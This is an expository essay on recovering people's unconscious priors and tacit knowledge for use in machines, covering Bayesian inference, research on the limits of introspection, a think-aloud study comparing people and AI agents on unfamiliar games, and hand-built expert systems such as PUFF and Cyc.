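# Recovering unconscious human knowledge for use in machines: the difficulty and the psychological methods

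## What unconscious priors are and why machines would need them

People know a great deal that they cannot put into words, and they use it constantly to see, speak, predict what will happen, and work out what other people want. Psychologists have tried to uncover this knowledge since the nineteenth century. Researchers in artificial intelligence now want it too, some to build it into machines and others to test machines against it.

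The order of English adjectives is an everyday example. Merriam-Webster's *Putting Adjectives in the Right Order* asks readers to describe a house using the words green, old and big, and predicts that they will say "big, old, green house". Native speakers do this without effort, but few could state the rule. People who learn English later often can, because their teachers make them memorise it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Explaining the ‘royal order’ of adjective placement* gives the order taught in class: opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose, noun.

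That list is only a rough summary of what speakers do. The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf* gives the counterexample of a "polyester little black dress", where the material comes before the size and the colour. The list also doesn't explain why speakers prefer one order to another. *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences* (Scontras, Degen and Goodman, 2017) tested one explanation, that speakers put an adjective farther from the noun the more people could disagree about whether it applies. Using 26 adjectives, 45 native speakers moved a slider to show their preference between pairs such as "the red small chair" and "the small red chair", and another 28 people rated how subjective each adjective was. Subjectivity accounted for 85% of the variance in the order ratings. With 78 adjectives and 473 speakers the figure fell to 51%, or 61% without superlatives such as "best",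 so the first result somewhat overstates how well the theory works. Every fluent speaker knows how to order adjectives, but linguists have proposed explanations for over a century without fully describing that knowledge. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the best models combining many factors explain only about 71% of human preferences.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

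A *prior* is what a mind assumes about the world before it sees the evidence at hand, written as a probability distribution over hypotheses. Before an English speaker finishes a phrase, for example, the listener presumably gives "big blue box" far more probability than "blue big box". The *likelihood* is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is the set of degrees of belief that results from combining the two, and Bayes' rule gives the combination:

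$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is the data, *P(h)* is the prior, *P(d | h)* is the likelihood and *P(h | d)* is the posterior. The posterior is proportional to the numerator, which is the prior times the likelihood. The denominator sums that product over all the hypotheses and only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

*Bayesian Models of Cognition* (Griffiths, 2024) illustrates the rule with grey clouds seen through a window in summer. The day may be sunny, it may be about to rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. Suppose two people stand at that window (the numbers are invented). One has lived in the town for years, and the other has just come from hills where fires burned on nearly one summer day in five. They agree on how often each kind of day produces a grey sky.

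| Hypothesis | Likelihood of a grey sky | Resident's prior | Resident's posterior | Newcomer's prior | Newcomer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Forest fire | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

For the resident, the product for rain is 0.80 × 0.38 = 0.304. The three products add up to 0.38, so the resident's belief in rain is 0.304 / 0.38 = 0.80, or 80%. The same steps give the newcomer a 60% belief in a fire. Neither has reasoned badly, though the resident looks for an umbrella while the newcomer sniffs for smoke.

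Rain and fire fit the sky equally well here, at 0.80 each, so only the prior separates them. An *inductive bias* is anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. A prior is one way to write such a bias. A habit of choosing the simplest rule that works is also an inductive bias, even if no one assigns probabilities to it.

Psychologists care about this arithmetic because they can also use it to work backwards from people's conclusions to their priors. An observer who knew the likelihoods and heard the two verdicts could divide each posterior by its likelihood, rescale, and recover both priors without asking either person what they had assumed. Griffiths recommends using the rule this way, by giving people different data, seeing which hypotheses they choose, and inferring the prior. But the observer needs the right likelihoods. If the observer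 thought that smoke rarely turns a whole sky grey, the recovered priors would be wrong, and the observer couldn't detect the mistake from the verdicts.

None of this requires people to do the multiplication in their heads, and on some tasks their judgments depart from it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people judging probabilities can focus on the evidence in front of them and neglect base rates, which a prior should include. According to Griffiths, defenders of Bayesian models reply that the models do better on more basic questions, such as whether an object belongs to a category. Another objection, more troubling for anyone who wants to recover priors, is that a modeller with enough freedom in choosing the prior can fit almost any behaviour. A fitted prior therefore describes only one data set until it is checked, either by measuring the prior independently (for example,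 from how often things really happen) or by using it to predict the result of a new experiment.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Suppose a lamp across the street has been lit five evenings in a row, and a learner must predict whether it will be lit tomorrow. If every possible pattern of lit and unlit evenings is equally probable, half of the patterns that begin with five lit evenings have a lit sixth evening, so the first five evenings are no help in predicting the sixth. A learner that always predicts more of the same does exactly as well, on average, as one that always predicts the opposite.

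The No Free Lunch theorem is the general form of this result. Averaged over every possible problem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, takes the theorem's central message to be that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. He also notes that the average gives every conceivable problem the same weight, though problems are not equally likely in the world people live in. Some learners do better than others in this world because their assumptions suit it, and they do worse on problems where those assumptions are false.

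People can also do worse when a task doesn't fit their priors. Chollet cites experiments in which people quickly find a near-shortest route through a small set of points on a plane. When the experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the crudest methods, going to the farthest remaining point each time.

In *Aerodynamics For Cognition* (2017), an essay on what the study of people can give to AI, Griffiths calls this trade a conservation of learning, because a bias towards one solution is a bias away from another. In his example, people trying to find out whether A causes B expect a real cause to make its effect much more probable, close to certain. Standard statistical tests don't assume this and need more data. A learner that does assume it needs only a few examples, but will presumably overlook causes that are weak or that prevent things from happening.

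### Helmholtz and Polanyi

The idea that such assumptions work outside awareness goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. As *Predictions not commands* recounts, he thought that signals from the retina could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see depth, and see objects that keep their size and colour. He proposed that we see whatever objects would have to be there to produce the image, and he called the brain's reasoning from effect to cause *unconscious inference*. Many different scenes could produce the same image, so the brain cannot choose between them by likelihood alone and needs a prior.

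Sunset was one of his examples. Everyone knows that the earth turns, yet everyone still sees the sun go down behind a stationary horizon. The assumption that produces this experience is less accessible than a forgotten fact, because people cannot correct it by learning the truth.

Helmholtz thought that this knowledge was learned rather than inborn. *Helmholtz at 200* quotes his summary that sensations are tokens whose meaning our intelligence must learn. According to *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, he also thought that both conscious and unconscious inferences could be studied empirically. Modern Bayesian theories of perception adopted much of this programme, and their proponents credit him for it. *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* collects their tributes, including the name of an early machine-perception system, the Helmholtz machine.

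Some researchers reject the idea that the brain holds priors and tests hypotheses. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* points to ecological psychology, the school of James Gibson, and to other work that describes perception as a coupling between an organism and its surroundings, with no hypothesis-testing inside. If these researchers are right, a prior is only an analyst's summary of behaviour, and nothing in the brain corresponds to it. That would matter a great deal to neuroscience but less to an engineer, who mostly needs the machine to behave as if it had the prior.

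Michael Polanyi approached the subject through skill and scientific practice. His *Personal Knowledge* (1958) introduced tacit knowing, and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) contains the line "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* shows in what a person does, but the person cannot put it into words. In a standard example, people can pick out a face they know among thousands but cannot say how they do it.

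Engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita had this problem in 1985, when they began work on a home bread-making machine and could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka. After watching him closely, imitating him and practicing, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team then needed a year of trial and error to make a prototype do the same, partly by adding ribs inside the dough case.

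### Three distinctions that people run together

What people do fluently and cannot explain is not necessarily innate, as research on adjective order shows. An influential school of linguists has held that an inborn hierarchy of adjective classes fixes the order in every language. Leivada and Westergaard (2019), in *Universal linguistic hierarchies are not innately wired*, asked 140 speakers of Greek to judge sentences as correct, wrong or neither. The speakers generally accepted both orders. For two of the three pairings of adjective classes, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and the supposedly forbidden orders took no longer to process. A three-point scale is coarse, and a person can accept both orders while still preferring one, so the result does not overturn the English slider experiment, but it is strong evidence against a rigid inborn rule.

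For many purposes, we don't need to know where a prior comes from. It only has to precede the evidence at hand, so it may come from earlier experience, a preference for simple explanations, or the genes. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) similarly argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that abilities appearing early in childhood are available to support later learning, whether the child learned or inherited them.

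Unconscious knowledge differs from knowledge that merely goes unspoken. Nobody mentions that a cup will not sink through the table, but anyone will say so when asked. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has a category for tacit knowledge of this kind, which people could describe if someone made the effort, and an interviewer may be able to draw it out. But no amount of effort brings the assumptions behind the sunset to mind, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour. The same knowledge can also be tacit in one person and explicit in another, as with the native speaker and the student who has memorised the adjective list.

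Finally, Lake and colleagues distinguish *intuitive physics*, such as the expectation that objects persist and are solid, from *intuitive psychology*, the mostly unstated theory by which people explain others' actions through beliefs, goals and feelings. A child watching someone play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen seeks rewards and avoids harm, and infers from its movements which objects are good or bad. An engineer can test a physical assumption by dropping a box, but an assumption about what someone wanted is harder to check because the person's own account may be unreliable.

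### What machines would do with human priors

The oldest reason for wanting these assumptions in a machine is that they let it learn from fewer examples. People learn a new word or causal relation from a handful of examples, and Lake and colleagues credit much of this to what children already assume about objects and people. They wrote in 2016, before large language models, so their comparison with the neural networks of the time is dated. Their reasoning still holds, because No Free Lunch implies that a learner that needs few examples must rely on its assumptions for what the examples don't provide.

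An old argument against modelling machines on people is that powered flight succeeded once inventors stopped copying birds. Griffiths replies that birds and jets both have to obey aerodynamics, so engineers can still learn from a bird's wing, and that human thought may likewise reveal constraints that apply to any intelligence. That hope is reasonable but so far mostly unconfirmed. The aeroplane argument does not apply where the machine's job is to deal with people, because the machine then has to get human quirks right. Griffiths complained in 2017 that AI had good models of images and text but lacked good models of people. A machine that predicts what someone will do needs information about what that person takes for granted. So does a machine that must act on what people mean, because inferring a wish from an action requires a model of how wishes produce actions.

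Machines learn some of this knowledge without anyone recovering it first. Jumelet and colleagues found that a language model with 12 billion parameters, given the rest of the sentence, preferred the order that people had used for 91.7% of adjective pairs. Choosing whichever order was more frequent in the training text matched people's order for 86.8%. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for fixed pairs of words joined by "and", models reliably recover which order is conventional but do less well on how strong the convention is. Habits of speech are about the easiest knowledge of this kind to learn from text, since every sentence displays them, and assumptions that people never write down are harder to learn this way.

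The remaining reason is fair comparison, which Chollet has worked out furthest. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defines intelligence as efficiency, which is schematically skill times the difficulty of generalising, divided by priors plus experience. A comparison between a person and a machine therefore means little unless we know what priors each started with.

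Chollet divides human priors into three kinds:

- *Sensorimotor priors* are built-in facts about one's own body and senses, such as the grasp reflex of a newborn. He sets them aside as too specific to matter, unless one is building an artificial body.
- *Meta-learning priors* govern how people learn. They may include the assumption that the world divides into parts within parts, or that things change continuously in space and time. A test should not correct for these, in his view, because they are the intelligence it is trying to measure.
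- *Knowledge priors* concern the outside world: objects, space, number, and agents with goals. These are the ones a fair test has to control.

He concedes that the boundaries are not sharp, since the human ability to navigate in two dimensions could count as knowledge or as a way of learning.

Chollet therefore demands that a test of intelligence explicitly and exhaustively describe every prior it assumes. Ordinary intelligence tests do not do this, although even understanding an arrow printed on a puzzle requires something the test-taker had to learn. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid of each pair turns into the second, and applies the change to a new grid. He based the test's list of priors on core knowledge, the theory that infants start with a few systems of assumptions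 about objects, agents, number and space.

Chollet also admits that developmental psychology has not settled which priors people have at birth, so it cannot yet meet the demand for a complete list. He adds that it is unclear whether ARC captures these priors correctly. One of his own puzzles shows how a list could fall short. A diagonal line grows across the grid until it hits a red obstacle, then rebounds. Chollet classes this as contact between objects, but his stated contact principle covers only that objects do not act at a distance or pass through one another. It leaves out which way an object goes after it hits something. A person who solves the puzzle has presumably seen many balls bounce. A machine with only the listed priors would fail the puzzle because of a gap in the list, and nobody could find that gap by rereading the list.

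## What people can and cannot report about their own thinking

The obvious way to find what is missing from a list like Chollet's is to ask people what they assume. Their answers are *introspective reports*, accounts of what went on in their own minds. If these reports were complete and accurate, a questionnaire would be enough to recover human priors, but psychologists have argued for half a century about how far to trust them.

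### Explaining a choice without observing its cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against trusting people's reports about their own thinking. They argued that people who explain a choice have usually not observed what caused it. Instead, people infer a plausible cause, much as they would for a stranger's choice, and mistake the inference for introspection. The title reverses the wording of Polanyi's line that we can know more than we can tell.

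In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Some of these people may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. That explanation is less plausible for another of their studies, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs,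 but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some were probably right, because at those rates about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most informative experiment. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant in four ways and then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. The experimenters measured a detail's true influence as the difference between the average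 ratings with and without it. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and only said how such details would influence them.

| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with true influences | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

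The readers' reports were accurate for intelligence, where everyone knows that academic success ought to count, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). For the other judgements the readers' reports were useless, yet they resembled the observers' guesses. With only five details, a correlation of −0.31 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.14, so each failure is weak evidence on its own. The agreement with observers is stronger evidence because it holds for all four judgements. The observers never read the file and gave much the same answers, so there is no reason to think that the readers got theirs by introspection.

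Nisbett and Wilson counted a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a clinical psychologist who correctly says which test scores influenced her diagnosis may simply remember from a textbook which scores to look at.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. One acquaintance insisted that he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But he couldn't say how the uncle's surname had come to him. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had tried to pick situations where people would be wrong. They were bad at picking them, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more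 accurate than the participants' reports.

### Choice blindness

These studies mostly compare groups. If more people say "Tide" after learning a word pair, the pair must have influenced some of them, but nobody can tell which ones. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present their method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought everyone cited without pursuing it further.

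Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

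People noticed at the time that the face they had chosen had been switched for the other one in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even when the experimenters included every sign of suspicion that came up later, the figure was at most 26%. People noticed the switch about as rarely when the two faces looked less alike. In the remaining trials, they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

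Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed and were too polite to say so. His group has since produced the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people who got the outcome they wanted through the wrong action rejected it with very high confidence, and that this changed their later preferences. People seem to work out what they chose partly from their own physical actions.

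Choice blindness shows that a fluent and confident reason can be false, but not how often ordinary reasons are false. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people routinely invent reasons, even for choices that nobody has tampered with. But some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn woman. Many other reasons could have applied to either face, and a quick preference between two strangers may have had few reasons behind it.

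### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did the most to restore the standing of verbal reports, argued that people can report what is in working memory, the small amount of information they are holding in mind at a given moment, and that experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's asked for something else. People cannot report an influence that never entered working memory. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two" because she already has those numbers in mind. If an experimenter asks why she began with the units, she has to search her memory or reason about herself, and her answer may be only a theory.

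Their method was the *think-aloud protocol*, a record of what people say while they work on a task. The experimenter tells people to say whatever they are thinking and avoids asking them to explain it.

Thinking aloud might change how people think. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked with people who worked in silence. Plain thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did (a correlation of −0.03). Asking people to describe or explain their thinking changed performance, usually for the better, as Ericsson and Simon's distinction predicts. Talking may still hurt performance on puzzles solved by sudden insight. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues found in 1993 that people who talked solved fewer of them, though later experiments did not always repeat the result.

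The two sides disagree less than their reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, and they conceded that they had not tried interrupting people mid-process or training them to watch the process. They also agreed that people know the intermediate results of their own thinking, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon wanted to record. Neither side thought that people could observe the processes that produced those results. Nisbett and Wilson, for example, considered it absurd to ask someone how much converging parallel lines had influenced a judgement of depth.

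In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks challenged the evidence for unconscious influences more directly. They argued that psychologists often call an influence unconscious after testing awareness poorly. A good test gives consistent results, comes soon after the decision, is sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge, and covers whatever drove the decision. By their account, the stocking study fails the last requirement. Shoppers probably inspected the pairs one at a time, and position mattered only because it determined the order. A shopper who compared each pair with the one before and denied that position influenced her could then be describing her reasoning correctly. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves wondered whether people were carrying over a habit of shopping around before committing. The objection is a good one, but it does not explain why a shopper would see any difference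 in quality between identical pairs.

In a well-known gambling task, players seemed to favour the better decks of cards before they could explain why. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, they found that players who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Researchers who want to recover priors should therefore ask specific questions, because people may be able to answer them even when they cannot answer vague ones.

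### Reporting the weights behind a choice

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of introspection, and it adopts Nisbett and Wilson's own rule. Its American participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. The researchers then fitted models to each person's choices and compared the fitted weights with the reported ones.

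The correlation between each person's two sets of weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 with films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their overall method of choosing, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

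Morris and colleagues then compared these reports with those of outside observers. Each observer saw all the choices one person had made, and the researchers paid observers according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus and still did better. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. So people know something about their own choices that an informed outsider does not. The researchers also tested whether this advantage came from private knowledge of what similar people prefer, but observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and so on did no better than others.

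This result differs from that of the job-applicant experiment partly because of what participants saw. Nisbett and Bellows put their five details in a long document that each person read once, and some of the details affected judgements in ways that no one would expect. Morris and colleagues displayed the same nine attributes 100 times, and their participants only had to assign numbers to them. Morris and colleagues also criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes, when only 40% of their own participants did. Researchers who use a model that misrepresents someone's method can mistake a truthful report for an error.

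The list of attributes is the weak point for recovering priors, because a questionnaire can measure the weight of a consideration only once somebody has thought of it. The experimenters had built the options themselves, so they knew what to ask about. Someone trying to find out what a person takes for granted doesn't have that list, and the person may be unable to write one.

Training in self-observation might let people report more of their thinking. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that some mental events go unreported only because people were attending to something else, just as viewers in a famous experiment missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through a scene they were watching closely. He acknowledges that the evidence is mostly circumstantial, with much of it coming from therapy and meditation. He also expects training to help people report high-level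 steps, such as trying to recall examples of a crime to judge how common it is, more readily than the memory search that supplies the examples.

### Thinking aloud in unfamiliar games

The think-aloud study *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to recording how people use their priors. It used ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles that consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by pressing keys and clicking, and can rely on little except what they already assume about objects and space.

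Each participant received three games and had up to an hour for each. The instructions asked them to say everything that went through their minds, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The instructions also stressed how detailed the spoken "explanation" should be. This is closer to explaining than Ericsson and Simon recommended, and it may have changed how people played. The researchers kept only completed games, which left 144 runs by 64 people across all 25 public games, with 136,876 actions matched to speech.

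Two of the researchers listed every *mechanism* in the games, meaning a rule such as "clicking a green support removes it". Code added to the games recorded when each mechanism first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, then read the transcripts alongside the actions and marked when each player first understood each mechanism. The researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 97.

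Liu and colleagues could date both when a player recognised a mechanism and when it first operated in 1,425 cases. In 57 of them (4.0%), the player recognised the mechanism before it first operated. For example, one player identified a green endpoint as the goal before the 14th action and first reached it on the 23rd. Liu and colleagues interpret such cases as evidence of prior knowledge, though some may reflect what players had learned on earlier levels.

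That 4% surely far understates how much players assumed, because it includes only the expectations they voiced or acted on conspicuously. For example, the list of mechanisms for one game includes the rule that a solid block stops the player. Nearly everyone must expect this before walking into a block, but few would say so, and the researchers did not accept ordinary movement as evidence of understanding.

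The comparison with language models has the same problem. Liu and colleagues collected published runs by agents built on Claude and GPT models. Many of the agents used a *harness*, software that helps a model remember, plan and test its ideas. The table compares the human runs with 119 successful runs by agents using three of these harnesses.

| Measure | People, 144 runs | Agents, 119 runs |
|---|---|---|
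| Runs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Runs with a coarse description of a mechanism | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions made with no hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| False conclusions about a mechanism (later corrected) | 15 (11) | 593 (451) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal (later recovered) | 1,002 (916) | 822 (728) |

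A coarse description leaves out details that matter. One player said that an enemy was following her path and that she planned to lead it on a detour, but she didn't work out how far behind it was. An agent playing the same game wrote down the five rows that an enemy patrolled and calculated that its round trip took eight moves. People may well think more coarsely than these agents, but they also had to speak while playing, whereas the agents wrote notes and code, which favour exact numbers.

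The number of false conclusions counted depends heavily on the form of the record. People failed at 1,002 attempts, so they probably held more than the 15 false beliefs about the rules that were counted. Liu and colleagues note that participants do not voice every change in their thinking, while agents state their conclusions in explicit, checkable form. More often than people did, the agents also recognised mechanisms before they operated, in 7% to 11% of cases depending on the system. This difference may also partly reflect how much the agents write down. Liu and colleagues did not control for the agents' settings or computing budgets, so they present the comparison only as a description.

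Both people and agents can succeed without leaving a full account of what they know. Every human player finished the game, but the records contain enough evidence to date the recognition of only 78% of the mechanisms they encountered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 games with a harness that preserved more of its reasoning between moves, but its public records showed that it had recognised only 41% of the mechanisms. With a plainer interface, the same model completed 12 games and left evidence for 78%.

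### Which assumptions reach speech

People are best at reporting what they hold in mind as they act, such as goals, guesses, plans and the options they are comparing. They can also say how much a consideration mattered if it was easy to notice and someone names it. They are much worse at reporting how an idea came to them, or influences that seem too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they looked at things. The same limits affect experts who leave out steps they no longer notice and people who condemn an act but cannot say why.

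Priors are especially easy to miss because people seldom think about an assumption that always holds. One player in Liu and colleagues' study thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and explained the idea aloud only while giving it up. The player voiced this assumption because the game contradicted it. The solid blocks behaved as expected, so players had no reason to mention them.

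## Writing background knowledge down by hand

Anyone who writes a program by hand has to mention even the solid blocks, because the program contains only what they put in it. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to supply such knowledge by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into statements a computer could use. Some then tried to do the same for what everybody knows.

### If-then rules from one expert

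The interviewing was often quite successful. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease that Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built with a medical centre in San Francisco. A patient breathed in and out through a tube while an instrument measured the flow and volume of air. PUFF combined these measurements with facts such as age and smoking history, and printed a diagnosis.

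All of PUFF's knowledge of diagnosis was in 55 if-then rules. One rule has four conditions: the airways are at least mildly obstructed, gas passes at least somewhat poorly from the lungs into the blood, the lungs hold at least 110% of the predicted volume, and the share of air left in them after breathing out is at least 10 percentage points above the prediction. If all four hold, the program adds emphysema to its conclusions with a weight of 0.9, where 1.0 means definite.

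Feigenbaum called the interviewers *knowledge engineers*. To build PUFF, they worked through 100 cases with one lung specialist, wrote the advice down as rules, and ran the growing program on further cases. The results sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist, because a wrong diagnosis could follow logically from the rules collected so far. The engineers and the specialist repaired the rules and tried again. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match the engineers required.

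No textbook contained these rules. Feigenbaum thought experts keep such knowledge private because they cannot state it, and wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Yet building PUFF took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than ten person-weeks of engineering.

Feigenbaum came to call this step the bottleneck of AI because every new subject needed another expert and another round of interviews and corrections. The engineers could reuse the reasoning machinery. They took PUFF's from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program, after removing its rules about infectious diseases. But they could not reuse the knowledge, and Feigenbaum believed that a program's performance came mainly from its knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. PUFF was also an easy case, because its inputs were numbers and its outputs came from a short list of diseases.

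Interest in the problem grew quickly. The organisers of a 1986 workshop on acquiring knowledge planned for about 40 specialists and received about 120 papers. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) contrasted the field's "unrealistic expectations" with the record of actual projects and offered guidelines for choosing problems that suited the method.

### What experts leave out

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for drawing out knowledge that experts omit when they simply describe their work. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one well-known version partly with fire commanders. In this version, the expert recounts a single difficult incident. The interviewer then goes back through it, stops wherever the expert could have acted differently, and asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next, and what a beginner would have missed.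 People can often answer specific questions like these.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then used cognitive task analysis with three other surgeons to make a checklist of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform only 3.6 of the 27 actions.

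In their own interviews, the teachers described 44% of the steps before any prompting and 66% after it, which still left out about a third.

The study was small, with three surgeons and five decisions, and its method could bias the result in either direction. The researchers scored transcripts, so a teacher who silently showed a step with her hands presumably got no credit for it. But the checklist came from the same kind of interview, so it would omit any step that all its sources took for granted.

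An earlier experiment supports this. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Those who had instruments and visual aids gave fuller descriptions. The one surgeon who received a cognitive task analysis interview gave a fuller and more accurate account than the others, but one surgeon is too few to estimate the size of that advantage.

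These interviews need a trained interviewer and hours of an expert's time, so researchers have begun to try language models as interviewers. In 2025 Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues had a model question simulated employees of invented companies to reconstruct the description of a dataset. Over 864 simulations, the model recovered about 95% of the information. But the simulated employees' knowledge was already in words, so the experiment tested only the easier part of the job, which is finding the right person and asking sensible follow-up questions.

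In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. About 65% described AI mainly as assisting them, and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude had found a nearly even split. The difference suggests that a cheaper interviewer will collect more introspective reports without making them more accurate. It doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the two samples contained different people and counted different things. A better test would score interviews by a model and by a human against a checklist like the surgeons'.

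### Cyc and naive physics

Expert systems also lacked knowledge that no expert would think to mention. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to describe a skin disease program that diagnosed measles when given the details of his rusty old car, because its programmers had not included the fact that cars don't catch diseases.

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that such programs lacked. His staff took sentences from ordinary texts, asked what the writer had assumed every reader already knew, and entered those assumptions in a logical language. They had to divide the statements into separate contexts because a statement can be true in one context and false in another. For example, vampires exist in the novel Dracula but not in the real world.

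The staff often discovered a missing assumption only when Cyc drew a silly conclusion. In one story, a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc's database included the fact that people have no electrical parts, but Cyc treated the razor as part of Fred while he was shaving, so it asked whether he was still a person. No one had thought to write down that holding a tool doesn't make it part of your body, and it is hard to see how an interviewer would have thought to ask about it.

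Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's company sold Cyc to businesses and government agencies, and it did useful work in some of them. But it never had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. It is hard to say how close it came. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. The number of statements doesn't show how close it came either, because nobody knows how many common sense would need.

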